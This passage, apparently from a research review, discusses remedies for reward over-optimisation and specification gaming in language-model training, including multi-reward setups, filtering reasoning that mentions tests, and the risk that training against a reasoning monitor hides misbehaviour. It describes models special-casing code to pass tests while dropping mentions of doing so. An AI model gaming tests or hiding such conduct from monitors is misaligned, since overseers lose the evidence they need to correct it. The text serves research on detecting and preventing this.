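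Another way to use several rewards is to reward a second property. In Chen and colleagues' factuality experiment, adding a reward term for relevance made GPT-4o prefer the answers more often. This approach helps only if the developer has thought of the right property. The persuasion study's reward model, for instance, had no term for accuracy, and accuracy fell. Correcting for length in DPO-style training did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. For repeated filtering, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* proposes alternating between conflicting rewards so that the model doesn't settle on one kind of output, and supports the proposal with theory.

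None of these remedies would have helped Azarbal and colleagues, because their labels were already correct. The simplest fix in their experiment was to keep the system prompt in the training examples. Another is to filter the reasoning as well as the solution, keeping only samples that never mention the tests. One of the researchers guessed that halving such mentions would reduce the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models, but they haven't reported trying it.

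Selecting on reasoning carries its own risk. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* warns that monitoring a model's reasoning during training can entrench misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't detect. A model trained only on innocent-looking reasoning might stop mentioning the tests but still special-case its code to pass them. The developer would then lose the evidence of the problem, so it may be safer to use the monitor only to inspect the finished model.
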